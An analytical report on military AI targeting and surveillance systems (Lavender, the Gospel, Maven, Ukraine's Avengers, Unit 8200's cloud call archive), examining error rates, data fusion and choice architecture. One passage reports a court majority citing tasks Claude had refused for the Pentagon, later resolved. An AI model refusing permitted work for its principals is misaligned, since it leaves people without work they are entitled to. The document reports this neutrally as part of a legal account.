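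The software then ranks everyone, and someone has to decide how high a score makes a person a suspect. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described ranking the results and setting this threshold. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that on days without enough targets, the military attacked at a lower threshold. At times it also defined "Hamas operative" more broadly, and the system then flagged police officers and civil defence workers. Lowering the threshold or broadening the definition can add thousands of suspects without any new information about them.

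### Why a low error rate can produce many wrong suspects

Suppose a territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters. A scoring system finds 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. These numbers are invented and are not an estimate for Lavender.

- The system flags 27,000 fighters and misses 3,000.
- It also flags 9,700 people who are not fighters, which is 1 per cent of the other 970,000.
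- Of the 36,700 people flagged, about 26 per cent are not fighters.

The system classified 98.7 per cent of adults correctly, but a system that flagged nobody would have been right about 97 per cent of them. People who are not fighters outnumber fighters by about 32 to 1, so even with a small error rate among them, the system wrongly flags many people.

The share of flagged people who are not fighters is f(1 − b) ÷ (sb + f(1 − b)), where b is the share of adults who are fighters, s is the share of fighters the system finds, and f is the share of other adults it wrongly flags. With only 10,000 fighters in the same population, this share rises to 52 per cent, even though the software's error rates are unchanged.

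Moving the cut-off changes both kinds of error. The rates in the first and last rows are also invented:

| Cut-off | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Total flagged | Share who are not fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher (finds 70%, wrongly flags 0.2%) | 21,000 | 1,940 | 22,940 | 8% |
| Original (finds 90%, wrongly flags 1%) | 27,000 | 9,700 | 36,700 | 26% |
| Lower (finds 95%, wrongly flags 3%) | 28,500 | 29,100 | 57,600 | 51% |

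Lowering the cut-off from the original level adds 20,900 people to the list, only 1,500 of them fighters, because most fighters had high scores and were already on it. But raising the cut-off makes the system miss 9,000 fighters, some of whom may go on to kill people.

A list that is 26 per cent wrong can still be useful for deciding whom to investigate. A randomly chosen adult has a 3 per cent chance of being a fighter, while someone on the list has a 74 per cent chance. The danger comes when the force treats the people on the list as if they had already been investigated.

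### The Gospel, Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings to attack. The Israeli military acknowledged the system in November 2023, saying it produced targets "at a fast pace". Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the military, said that an AI system had generated 100 new targets a day during the fighting of May 2021, whereas the military had at times produced 50 a year in Gaza. His figures do not show how many of the extra targets were valid. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published later in November 2023, drew on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. One source in the targeting division described working through a checklist and being judged by the number of targets produced.

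According to +972 Magazine, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak it flagged 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, the military allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, checking only that the target was male, usually by listening to a voice. The reasoning was that the armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. This check couldn't catch a wrongly flagged man. A strike still needed a separate assessment of expected civilian deaths.

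"Where's Daddy?" tracked the people on the lists and alerted an officer when one of them entered his family home. The military often bombed people there because homes were easier to find than fighters on the move. Several sources said bombs sometimes hit a house when the target was not inside, because officers had not checked in real time. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

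The sources disagree about how long the mass bombing of junior militants went on. One said it lasted only the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. But by the magazine's account, the approval to adopt Lavender's lists came at about the two-week point, and another source said the military added tens of thousands of names to the tracking systems some weeks later. The figure of 37,000 covers everyone the system flagged, whether or not the military attacked them, and there is no public count of the strikes that began with a Lavender score.

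### What "90 per cent accurate" meant

The military reportedly approved the lists after intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had flagged and found that it had correctly flagged 90 per cent of them. Because everyone in the sample had been flagged, the 10 per cent error rate applies directly to the list, without a further base-rate calculation. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were wrongly flagged. A sample of 300 would put the true error rate at roughly 7 to 13 per cent, so the size of the sample was not the main problem.

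A bigger problem is that +972 Magazine uses two different standards for a correct result. It describes the check as a test of "affiliation with Hamas", but also writes that the other 10 per cent were not members of Hamas's military wing. Hamas governed Gaza, so a police officer could be affiliated with it without being a fighter. If the checkers counted such officers as correct results, the share of people on the list who were not fighters was higher than 10 per cent.

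The sample also tested the system at only one moment, and the error rate probably rose when officers lowered the threshold, as in the invented example. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, whom the military then bombed at home. In such cases, the score may have been correct for the phone's old owner and the phone matched to the wrong person only later, an error that checking scores alone would not detect.

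B. nevertheless defended the system, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". He has a point, since grief and anger also cause mistakes. Another officer argued that there was no time to investigate every junior militant. But time was short partly because the military had decided to attack junior militants at home. In earlier wars, these sources said, it had reserved such strikes for senior commanders and investigated each one individually.

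### The Israeli military's denial

Israel's military, the IDF, denied in a statement to The Guardian that it uses an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. The IDF's directives require analysts to verify independently that each target is lawful.

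Parts of this are compatible with the officers' account, since a list of suspects is not a list of confirmed operatives, and officers can break or loosely interpret a directive. But the two sides contradict each other on whether the software predicts who is a militant. The 2023 lecture supports the officers on this point. Its slides, which +972 Magazine obtained, illustrate a tool that learns the features of known Hamas operatives and rates other Palestinians by their similarity to them. The lecturer said the military first used the tool in May 2021, and stressed that people make the final decisions. The lecture is good evidence that the military had a scoring tool, but it doesn't show how carefully officers reviewed the results after October 2023. The public evidence on that is mostly anonymous testimony.

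Later studies have not settled the question. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, pointed out that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the military's systems, but still judged that the evidence suggested more interest in speed than in accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools, including these three, and concluded that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Nadibaidze and colleagues (November 2024) could not independently verify the reports.

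### How well Maven detects objects

Finding a tank in a picture has proved difficult, but it is easier than finding a member of Hamas in phone records, because people mostly agree on what a tank is. The US military's Maven programme began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week into combat trials that December, Maven's first algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy.

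Drawing on the journalist Katrina Manson's book about Maven, Kraus (2026) describes a rougher start in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. Special operations troops in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found that it sometimes helped, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. Yet more than half of its detections were wrong. The 80 per cent figure could still be correct. Most drone video shows empty ground, so a few false alarms an hour can outnumber the real people and vehicles, much as wrongly flagged civilians can outnumber fighters.

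Accuracy also depended heavily on location. According to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. In tests involving the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes how the models struggled with snow and tanks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. American staff gathered new satellite images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight, and the models then began to find Russian vehicles.

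All these figures are now old. In May 2024, the head of the US agency that runs much of Maven claimed that its models "meet or exceed" human performance at detecting, classifying and tracking objects, as Nadibaidze and colleagues report. This is plausible because computer vision has improved quickly, but the claim is general and has no published error rate, and the Philippine result shows why the test location matters. In March 2026, Manson said that automatic target recognition had still not succeeded on the attack drones the Pentagon was developing, partly because it was hard to fit the software to many kinds of drone.

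### Ukraine's 70 per cent

According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain*, the ministry's Avengers software identifies 70 per cent of enemy military equipment in real time, using more than 100,000 video streams a month. The ministry lets developers train their own systems on the same dataset, which contains 5 million labelled frames from military missions.

It is unclear what the 70 per cent is a share of. It could be everything visible in the video, or everything that human analysts found in the same footage. It can hardly be all the Russian equipment at the front, because nobody has a complete count. If the baseline is what analysts found, equipment that both they and the software missed doesn't count as a miss. The remaining 30 per cent may also be the best-hidden vehicles, which could include the most important ones.

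The ministry gives no false-alarm rate either. Suppose 1,000 vehicles are visible and the software finds 700 of them. If it also raises 100 false alarms, one alert in eight is wrong; if it raises 2,100, three in four are wrong. The headline figure is 70 per cent in both cases. "Identifies" could also mean recognising a tank, recognising the model, or telling a Russian tank from a Ukrainian one of the same Soviet design.

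The ministry says that the software can save analysts up to 90 per cent of their time on this work and that a person makes the final decision to strike. If analysts check each alert, a tool that finds most of the equipment in 100,000 video streams could be very useful even with many false alarms. But the same false-alarm rate would be far more dangerous in a city full of civilian trucks.

### A van in Barisha

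In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), again using Manson's reporting, recounts that most American surveillance was focused on the compound, and the people watching missed a vehicle about 300 metres away. Maven's software detected it, the ground commander called in an attack, and helicopters fired on the vehicle.

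A survivor named Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. His friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died. Barakat lost his right arm and partly lost the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

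The software correctly detected a vehicle that people had missed, but the detection couldn't show who was inside or why they were driving there. A commander in the middle of a raid had good reason to worry that an approaching vehicle carried fighters coming to help al-Baghdadi. If Barakat's account is right, though, the men were in danger because the detector worked. Even a perfect detector would have marked the same vehicle, and the commander would still have needed another way to find out who the men were.

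### Suchman on accuracy

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argues in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* that military claims about accuracy confuse whether a weapon hits its chosen target with whether that person or object was a legitimate target in the first place. Better guidance helps only with hitting the target. Her argument borrows a distinction from debates about missile defence in the 1980s, when critics pointed out that a system can fully meet a specification that doesn't fit the real world.

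The missiles at Minab probably hit the building they were aimed at, which was a school. Whether a building is a school is a clear fact that a database can get right. Suchman, however, thinks that categories such as "militant" are themselves doubtful in wars where the enemy wears no uniform. In her view, American counterterrorism forces have relied largely on ethnic and behavioural profiling, and treated association with a suspect category as enough to make someone a threat. One of Lavender's users raised the same problem when he asked +972 Magazine whether someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or who left it years ago, counts as an operative. More phone data won't answer that question, and the rule of distinction doesn't fully answer it, because somebody still has to decide who counts as a fighter.

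Suchman supports her case with figures from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism on US drone strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2015. They list 52 of the 3,341 people killed as high-value targets, 534 as civilians and 190 as children. The other 2,565, more than three-quarters, are listed only as "other". The figures are good evidence that the public can't check official claims of precision, but weaker evidence that the targeting was wrong, because some of the "others" may well have been fighters.

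The best reply is that better detection can protect civilians without settling who is a militant, for example by recognising a child in a courtyard. Kraus quotes a member of the Maven team who claimed that the ten civilians killed in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone cameras sooner. That claim is too confident, because the strike cell's main mistake was taking an aid worker for a bomber. But a child was visible on the video minutes before the strike, and software might have flagged the child in time. Kraus accepts that AI can save lives in this way, but thinks its overall effect on civilian deaths is unclear, partly because faster targeting may lead to more strikes.

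This reply doesn't challenge Suchman's distinction, but it weakens her conclusion that automated analysis "can only serve to exacerbate" the problem. The effect depends partly on what a force uses the software to find. Recognising a tank or a child is a much better-defined task than recognising a militant.

People also use vague categories, and scoring software at least lets a force measure its errors by checking a sample, as the Israeli military reportedly did, which is an advantage over thousands of unrecorded hunches. But the measurement depends on how the checkers define a fighter. If they share the developers' loose definition of a "Hamas operative", they will count a flagged rescue worker as a correct result.

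## Joining the data in Maven and in commercial clouds

Fusion means combining data from several sources into one description of a place, object or person. A commander usually sees a truck marked by a detector and a phone marked by a scoring system on the same map, along with old database entries and other people's reports. Fusion can put a forgotten correction next to an old label, which might have saved the school in Minab, but it can also hide a disagreement between two sources by showing both as a single symbol.

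### How fusion works

A satellite image is a grid of pixels with a time and a position. An intercepted call is a sound file with two phone numbers, and a target record is a set of fields. Software can't compare them until it has turned them into the same kind of thing. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, describe military decision-support systems as taking in many streams of data, connecting them and keeping one shared store of knowledge up to date. In simplified form, the work has four steps:

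1. Translation. The software converts each feed into a common model made of objects (a building, a truck, a person), links between them ("parked at", "called") and events (a delivery, a phone call).
2. Merging. It decides which entries describe the same thing, usually from position, name or number, and joins them.
3. Settling conflicts. Where the joined entries disagree, a rule picks a winner, or the software keeps both versions.
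4. Display. The result appears as a point on a map, with a symbol for what it is.

Doubt is easily lost in the first step. If an analyst writes "possibly a garage, look again", the common model may store only "garage" and leave the rest in a remarks box that few people open.

### How two reports become one icon

Suppose a force has an old database record of a walled compound and a new report on the same place from a drone analyst. The record, the report and the rules for merging them are invented.

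| Field | Database record | Drone report | Merged record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Military vehicle depot | Probably a bus garage | Military vehicle depot |
| Position | North gate | Main yard, 60 metres away | Main yard |
| Last observed | June 2017 | 4 May 2026 | 4 May 2026 |
| Remarks | None | Children boarding a bus | One remark attached |
| Number of sources | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The software merges the two records because they are close together and both concern vehicles. It takes the compound's function from the official database and its position and date from the newest report. Each rule is sensible by itself, but together they give a nine-year-old label a date from this May. The compound becomes one red icon with two sources, and a commander could reasonably conclude that both sources confirmed it was a depot, although one contradicted that.

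Suppose each source is right 80 per cent of the time, and a depot and a garage were equally likely before either source reported. If two independent sources both report a depot, the chance of a depot rises to about 94 per cent. If the second source copied the first, the chance stays at 80 per cent. If one reports a depot and the other a garage, the chance is 50 per cent, and the age of the database record should lower it further.

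Software that only counts sources would treat all three cases alike. Lindsay calls the copied case circular reporting. Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain* (2026), a newsletter essay about Maven, recounts how circular reporting made the wrong location in Belgrade look well checked.

A safer design would store each report as a separate claim, with its source, the date of observation and the date of entry. The map would show a divided icon marked "depot or bus garage?", and the site could not move to a target list until a named person had settled the question and written down why. Analysts could also undo a merge that turned out to be wrong.

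If the divided icon marks every conflict, thousands of sites will carry warnings about small disagreements over spelling or position, and staff will stop reading them. The designers could reserve the icon for conflicts that would change the decision, such as whether a site's use is military or civilian. But they would have to list those conflicts in advance, and any kind they failed to foresee would stay hidden. Public accounts of Maven describe its screens in far more detail than its rules for merging data, so outsiders can't tell which design it resembles.

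### From drone video to the Maven Smart System

Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, set up Maven's original drone-video project in April 2017. The general overseeing it said analysts were spending 80 per cent of their time on mundane tasks, according to Artificial Bureaucracy. Google took the contract but withdrew in 2018, after more than 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest.

Palantir then turned Maven into a much broader platform (Tom's Hardware, *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, 2026). In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Probasco counted at least 21 private companies involved in the version that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop.

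The corps did so through exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers practised finding targets, checking that they were lawful, assigning them to units and firing live rounds at practice targets. The first test, in August 2020, did not go especially well, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, but by 2022 the system was central to the corps' targeting. Developers revised it in 90-day cycles, working alongside soldiers. When the soldiers noticed that changing weather was making an algorithm less accurate, for example, they could have the developers improve it.

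Maven now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Claude was added in late 2024, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Katrina Manson puts the number of data feeds at more than 179. Palantir cites more than 150 sources in its own demonstrations. Several feeds can carry copies of the same report, so the number of independent sources must be smaller than either figure.

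Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record", which gives a project stable funding over several years.

### Twenty people instead of 2,000

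The best-known claim about Maven is that it lets 20 people do the work of 2,000. It comes from Probasco's study, which drew on interviews with members of the corps, Pentagon staff and contractors, and on a visit to one exercise. She wrote that the corps had shown it could match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps' cell had roughly 20 people, while the Iraq cell had the benefit of more than 2,000 staff.

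The comparison is between an exercise and a war. In an exercise, the organisers know where the practice targets are, no families live beside them and nobody is trying to deceive the sensors. Probasco's paper doesn't define the performance that the corps matched, and the details of the system are too sensitive to publish. Later versions of the claim sound firmer. *Beyond Targeting*, which Probasco co-wrote, says that 20 people accomplished work that "had required" 2,000. A hundredfold saving in a real war is unproven, though the software plausibly saved a great deal of labour, since Probasco describes the older process as manual and inefficient.

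Matching the speed of 2003 is also little evidence of choosing the right targets. Marc Garlasco, the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting during that invasion, recommended fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders, and none killed its intended target, according to Artificial Bureaucracy.

The same essay cites Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe's study of the invasion's air operations centre. British officers led some of the shifts there, under tighter rules of engagement, and took more time to reconsider the risks before approving a strike. Their shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage. The tighter rules may explain much of that, and a few shifts are a small sample. Even so, a comparison based on speed and staff numbers would show only that these officers slowed approvals.

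### What the output figures count

Officials and reporters describe Maven's output with figures that look comparable but count different things.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 an hour | Army leaders, as a goal (Probasco) | Decisions to choose or dismiss a target |
| 1,000 an hour | Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, March 2026 (Tom's Hardware) | Recommendations the software can generate |
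| 1,000 a day, rising to 5,000 with language models | Manson, May 2026 (GZERO Media) | Targets the system can process |
| 13,000 in 38 days | The White House, April 2026 (Klare) | Targets that US forces struck in Iran |

Whitworth's agency ran Maven at the time. The Army's goal of a thousand recommendations an hour would come to 24,000 a day, nearly five times Manson's higher figure, so the two can hardly be measuring the same thing at the same pace. The Army's goal includes targets that people reject, which matters because a quick rejection may spare a building. Artificial Bureaucracy calculates that the goal would give each member of a 20-person cell 72 seconds per decision.

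The 13,000 strikes over 38 days average about 340 a day. If Maven had processed 5,000 targets on each of those days, US forces would have struck about 7 per cent of them. Manson's figures therefore describe how many candidates the system could process, not how many were valid or led to strikes. The count of strikes is also ambiguous, because a naval base with ten buildings might count as one target or ten. The White House said every target was a legitimate military one, but news organisations documented the destruction of civilian buildings.

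It is also unclear how language models could have produced a fivefold rise. Artificial Bureaucracy argues that they contribute little of importance, because older kinds of software detect the objects and combine the sensor data, while the language model summarises documents and answers questions. Klare writes that commanders can use the version with Claude to list targets by type and to produce new lists from damage reports within minutes. Both descriptions could be right. If staff spend most of their time reading reports and writing up targets, a tool that only processes text could raise output a great deal even if the system detected no more objects.

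### One screen over old databases

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven had replaced "eight or nine systems" with a single display. By September the number was "six, eight, ten", according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) reports that Maven is also spreading into logistics, supply chains, budgets and force readiness.

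Joining the data saves work and reduces the risk of error. Staff used to look something up in one system, compare it with a second and copy the result into a third by hand, and they could mistype a coordinate each time. According to Artificial Bureaucracy, they can now turn a point on the map into a formal detection and send it into the targeting process with three clicks.

Maven replaced tools for viewing and analysing data, but it did not replace MIDB, the official target database, so it can still display very old records. Stanley has called Maven an "abstraction layer", a software term for something that hides underlying complexity. Analysts who had to open MIDB separately at least knew that an entry came from there. On a shared map, a ten-year-old label and a detection from this morning can look equally recent unless the display shows their ages. Maven's map outlines in blue only the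 no-strike zones that somebody has listed.

Joining the data also requires access to it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco studied two possible uses of such software outside Maven's usual work, resupplying artillery and planning air missions. In both, they found that the main obstacle was access to data. Individual units kept much of it in PowerPoint slides and their own spreadsheets, as the task force in Anbar had done.

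### Curated records and bulk archives

Whoever compiles a target record decides in advance what is worth writing down, but a force with a bulk archive decides what matters only when somebody searches it.

An archive can therefore preserve facts that no curator wanted. For example, a good search of old intelligence reports might have found the Chinese embassy's correct address in Belgrade. But nobody has checked most of what an archive contains, and nobody answers for its contents the way a responsible producer answers for an official record.

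The best-documented recent example is the archive of Palestinian phone calls kept by Israel's Unit 8200. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* and The Guardian's *'A million calls an hour'* reported in August 2025 that the unit had been storing the calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform since 2022. Their joint investigation with Local Call used leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli intelligence.

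Before the move, the unit could store the calls of tens of thousands of people it had defined as suspects. Azure let it store the calls of millions, and staff described the aim as "a million calls an hour". By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though some of the data may belong to other units. Listening to that much audio would take 100,000 people a year of full-time work. The unit therefore has to search the archive to use it, and how it searches largely determines which calls anyone hears.

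### Searching for grounds

The Guardian reported that the unit usually kept calls for about a month and could keep them longer. If officers became interested in someone, they could play back that person's conversations from three weeks earlier. Under the old system, they would have had to select the person before the calls took place.

After a bombing, investigators can use the data to trace whom the bomber phoned. Several of the sources said the system had prevented attacks and saved Israeli lives, though it didn't prevent the Hamas-led attack of October 2023.

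Three Unit 8200 sources said that officers had also used the archive to prepare air strikes in Gaza. One said that officers planning to strike a person in a crowded area would examine the calls of people nearby. The published account does not give the purpose, which might have been to estimate how many civilians were present or to locate the target.

Another use of the archive worried some of the sources. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the military needed to arrest someone but didn't have a good enough reason, the archive was "where they find the excuse". Some in the unit claimed that officers had also used it to justify killings after the fact.

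A large archive makes this easy even if nobody invents anything. Suppose, for illustration, that a person who has done nothing wrong makes ten calls a day, and one innocent call in 1,000 sounds incriminating out of context, perhaps because of a joke or an ambiguous word. The chance of finding at least one such call is about 26 per cent in a month of stored calls and about 97 per cent in a year.

If n is the number of stored calls and e is the chance that any one of them sounds incriminating, the chance of finding at least one that does is 1 − (1 − e)^n. A suspicious remark is weaker evidence the longer the archive goes back, because nearly everyone makes one eventually. Officers can limit the problem by deciding what they are looking for before they search, looking just as hard for signs of innocence, and recording how many calls they searched. Someone who has already chosen the person and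 needs a reason has little incentive to take these steps.

### Microsoft's response

In May 2025, before the investigation appeared, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After publication, Microsoft (2025) hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a formal review and said its standard terms prohibit storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians.

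On 25 September 2025, Microsoft switched off certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit in Israel's defence ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, its president, Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. That finding is hard to reconcile with the Israeli military's statement that Microsoft "is not and has not been working with the IDF" on storing or processing data.

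Microsoft's finding supports the reports about storage more than the reports about air strikes. Citing its customers' privacy, the company reviewed only its own business records, not the stored data. That was still true when the review ended in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026). Smith acknowledged that the journalists' sources had information the company could not access. The evidence that officers used the calls to plan strikes therefore remains the testimony of anonymous intelligence sources. Microsoft has since promised stricter checks before it signs deals with security agencies, but it will find it hard to notice when a customer breaks the rules if it won't look at the customer's data.

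Cutting off the service also didn't destroy the archive. The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief* (2026) reports that after the investigation appeared, the data seems to have left the country where Microsoft stored it, and that sources told The Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move it to Amazon's cloud.

### Dependence on companies

A force that rents storage also depends on buildings it may not be able to defend. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third facility in Bahrain. Keeping copies in other countries can protect the data against such attacks but brings legal risks. According to +972 Magazine, Israel's justice ministry warned in 2022 that European human rights laws might lead to orders restricting the supply of cloud services to Israel.

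The Pentagon wants more data centres of its own. Mazol said in September that the Pentagon can't use commercial data centres to train an AI model on classified data, and that it was asking Congress to fund government-owned centres run by contractors.

Companies can also set conditions on how a military uses their products. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, Hegseth publicly ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude, but required the company to keep providing the model for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States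 Department of War*.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company, finding that one designation was invalid and unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim".

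On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government version of Claude after delivery. The majority thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority also cited tasks the model had refused, although Anthropic later resolved those problems.

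The Pentagon's concern is reasonable, because a commander needs to know that a tool will work during an operation. But almost any company that trains and updates a model has the kind of influence the court described, including the companies that replaced Anthropic.

The appeals ruling remains in force, so contractors that use Claude in government work face legal risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse (2026) thought it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

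The Pentagon signed a replacement contract with OpenAI within hours of blacklisting Anthropic. According to Artificial Bureaucracy, swapping one language model for another is often a simple change of settings. Replacing Palantir would probably be much harder. More than 100,000 people have learned to work in Maven, and a new supplier would have to rebuild the connections to Maven's feeds and the rules for deciding which records describe the same place.

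## How options are ranked, limited and presented

Once Maven has put a target on the map, it can also suggest which aircraft or other weapon to use against it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how a user selects a detected target, sees which aircraft and other weapons are nearby, and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. An algorithm can propose and rank the candidates. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same program.

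Choice architecture is the way options are selected, ordered and displayed, which influences what people choose. The term comes from behavioural economics. A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level will probably sell more fruit, though customers can still buy cake. Woodcock's doctoral thesis in law, *Human-machine (learning) interactions* (2026), applies the idea to targeting. She argues that officers may keep the power to decide while machine-learning systems "enable and constrain the choice architectures" within which they decide.

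### What appears, in what order, and with what default

In a hypothetical case, intelligence suggests that a truck parked in a village is carrying rockets. The commander's screen shows three ways to strike it but leaves out a fourth option.

| Option | Minutes needed | Expected civilian deaths | On the screen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet with a large bomb | 4 | 8 | Yes |
| Drone with a small missile | 6 | 3 | Yes |
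| Rocket artillery | 9 | 5 | Yes |
| Follow the truck and strike outside the village | 40 | 0 | No |

The fourth option, following the truck, is missing because the software builds its list from a database of available weapons.

The order of the other three depends on a formula. Suppose the software scores each option as its minutes plus w times its expected deaths, and puts the lowest score at the top. The jet comes first if w is 0, but if w is 1 the drone comes first, with a score of 9 to the jet's 12. They change places at w = 0.4, so anyone who sets w lower is treating one expected civilian death as less bad than 24 seconds of delay, perhaps without having thought of it in those terms. Even if the screen showed the fourth option, it would come first only with w above about 11, because the formula adds every minute to the score.

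CSIS gives no formula for Maven's ranking. The factors it lists don't include civilian harm, though staff may assess that at another step.

The default is the option that takes the least effort. Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, points out in *The Triage Trap* that if approving a target takes one click and questioning it takes five, approval becomes the default. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Palantir representatives described an even shorter process, in which the software sends the target to an aircraft's fire-control computer and the pilot only has to confirm by releasing the missile. Palantir's UK defence lead said that a human remains in the loop and that the military decides how far to automate, within legal bounds.

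Routines can also create defaults. A planned strike usually goes ahead unless somebody stops it, while a strike on a newly found target usually needs approval first.

Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real targeting system. Participants tended to distrust the AI's advice, especially when a strike threatened many civilians. This is good evidence that people can resist what a screen recommends, but much weaker evidence about whether they would notice an option the screen left out.

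### Waiting, capture, negotiation and doing nothing

Published descriptions of targeting software mostly cover finding targets and matching weapons to them. They rarely mention an option for waiting, capturing someone, negotiating or leaving a target alone.

Waiting can be the best choice even under fire. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* recounts how Houston Cantwell, now a retired US brigadier general, was escorting an army convoy in Afghanistan in his F-16 in 2010 when it was attacked from a town. The rules would have let him drop 500-pound bombs on the buildings the attackers were firing from. He and his wingman held back because the bombs would have destroyed neighbouring buildings, and the attack did not seem to be killing anyone. A list sorted by time to strike would have put Cantwell's F-16 ahead of the gunship that arrived fifteen minutes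 later and destroyed the firing positions.

Capture is harder to fit on the same list. It needs troops, transport and somewhere to hold the prisoner, and it puts soldiers at risk, but it may produce information that a bomb would destroy. Another office usually handles negotiation, as it did with the tribes in Anbar. There is no range or fuel level to display for doing nothing, though officers validating a target are supposed to ask what would happen if they left it alone.

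A map of aircraft can't reasonably be expected to include diplomatic options. A commander planning next week's strikes has time to ask a political adviser about negotiation and have staff work out how to carry out a capture, but a commander with three minutes to decide will probably have to use what is on the screen.

Talbert uses the term "triage trap" for cases in which AI-enabled procedures determine which options reach the commander. He distinguishes this from automation bias, which concerns options that people can see. Training people to be sceptical helps with automation bias, but being sceptical about the jet won't help the commander discover that staff could have followed the truck.

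### Who makes the decision?

The argument that choice architecture moves part of a decision away from the commander has four steps:

1. Commanders usually choose among the options they are shown.
2. Data fields, rankings and presets largely fix what those options are and how they look.
3. Programmers, database managers and headquarters staff set these things earlier, often without any particular target in mind.
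4. Those people therefore make part of the decision, perhaps without knowing it.

The first premise needs the word "usually" because a commander can always ask for something else. The premise is most accurate when time is short. The conclusion also applies to only part of the decision. In the truck example, whoever chose w decided whether a weapon expected to kill eight civilians would appear above one expected to kill three, but did not decide to attack the truck, and the commander could still refuse.

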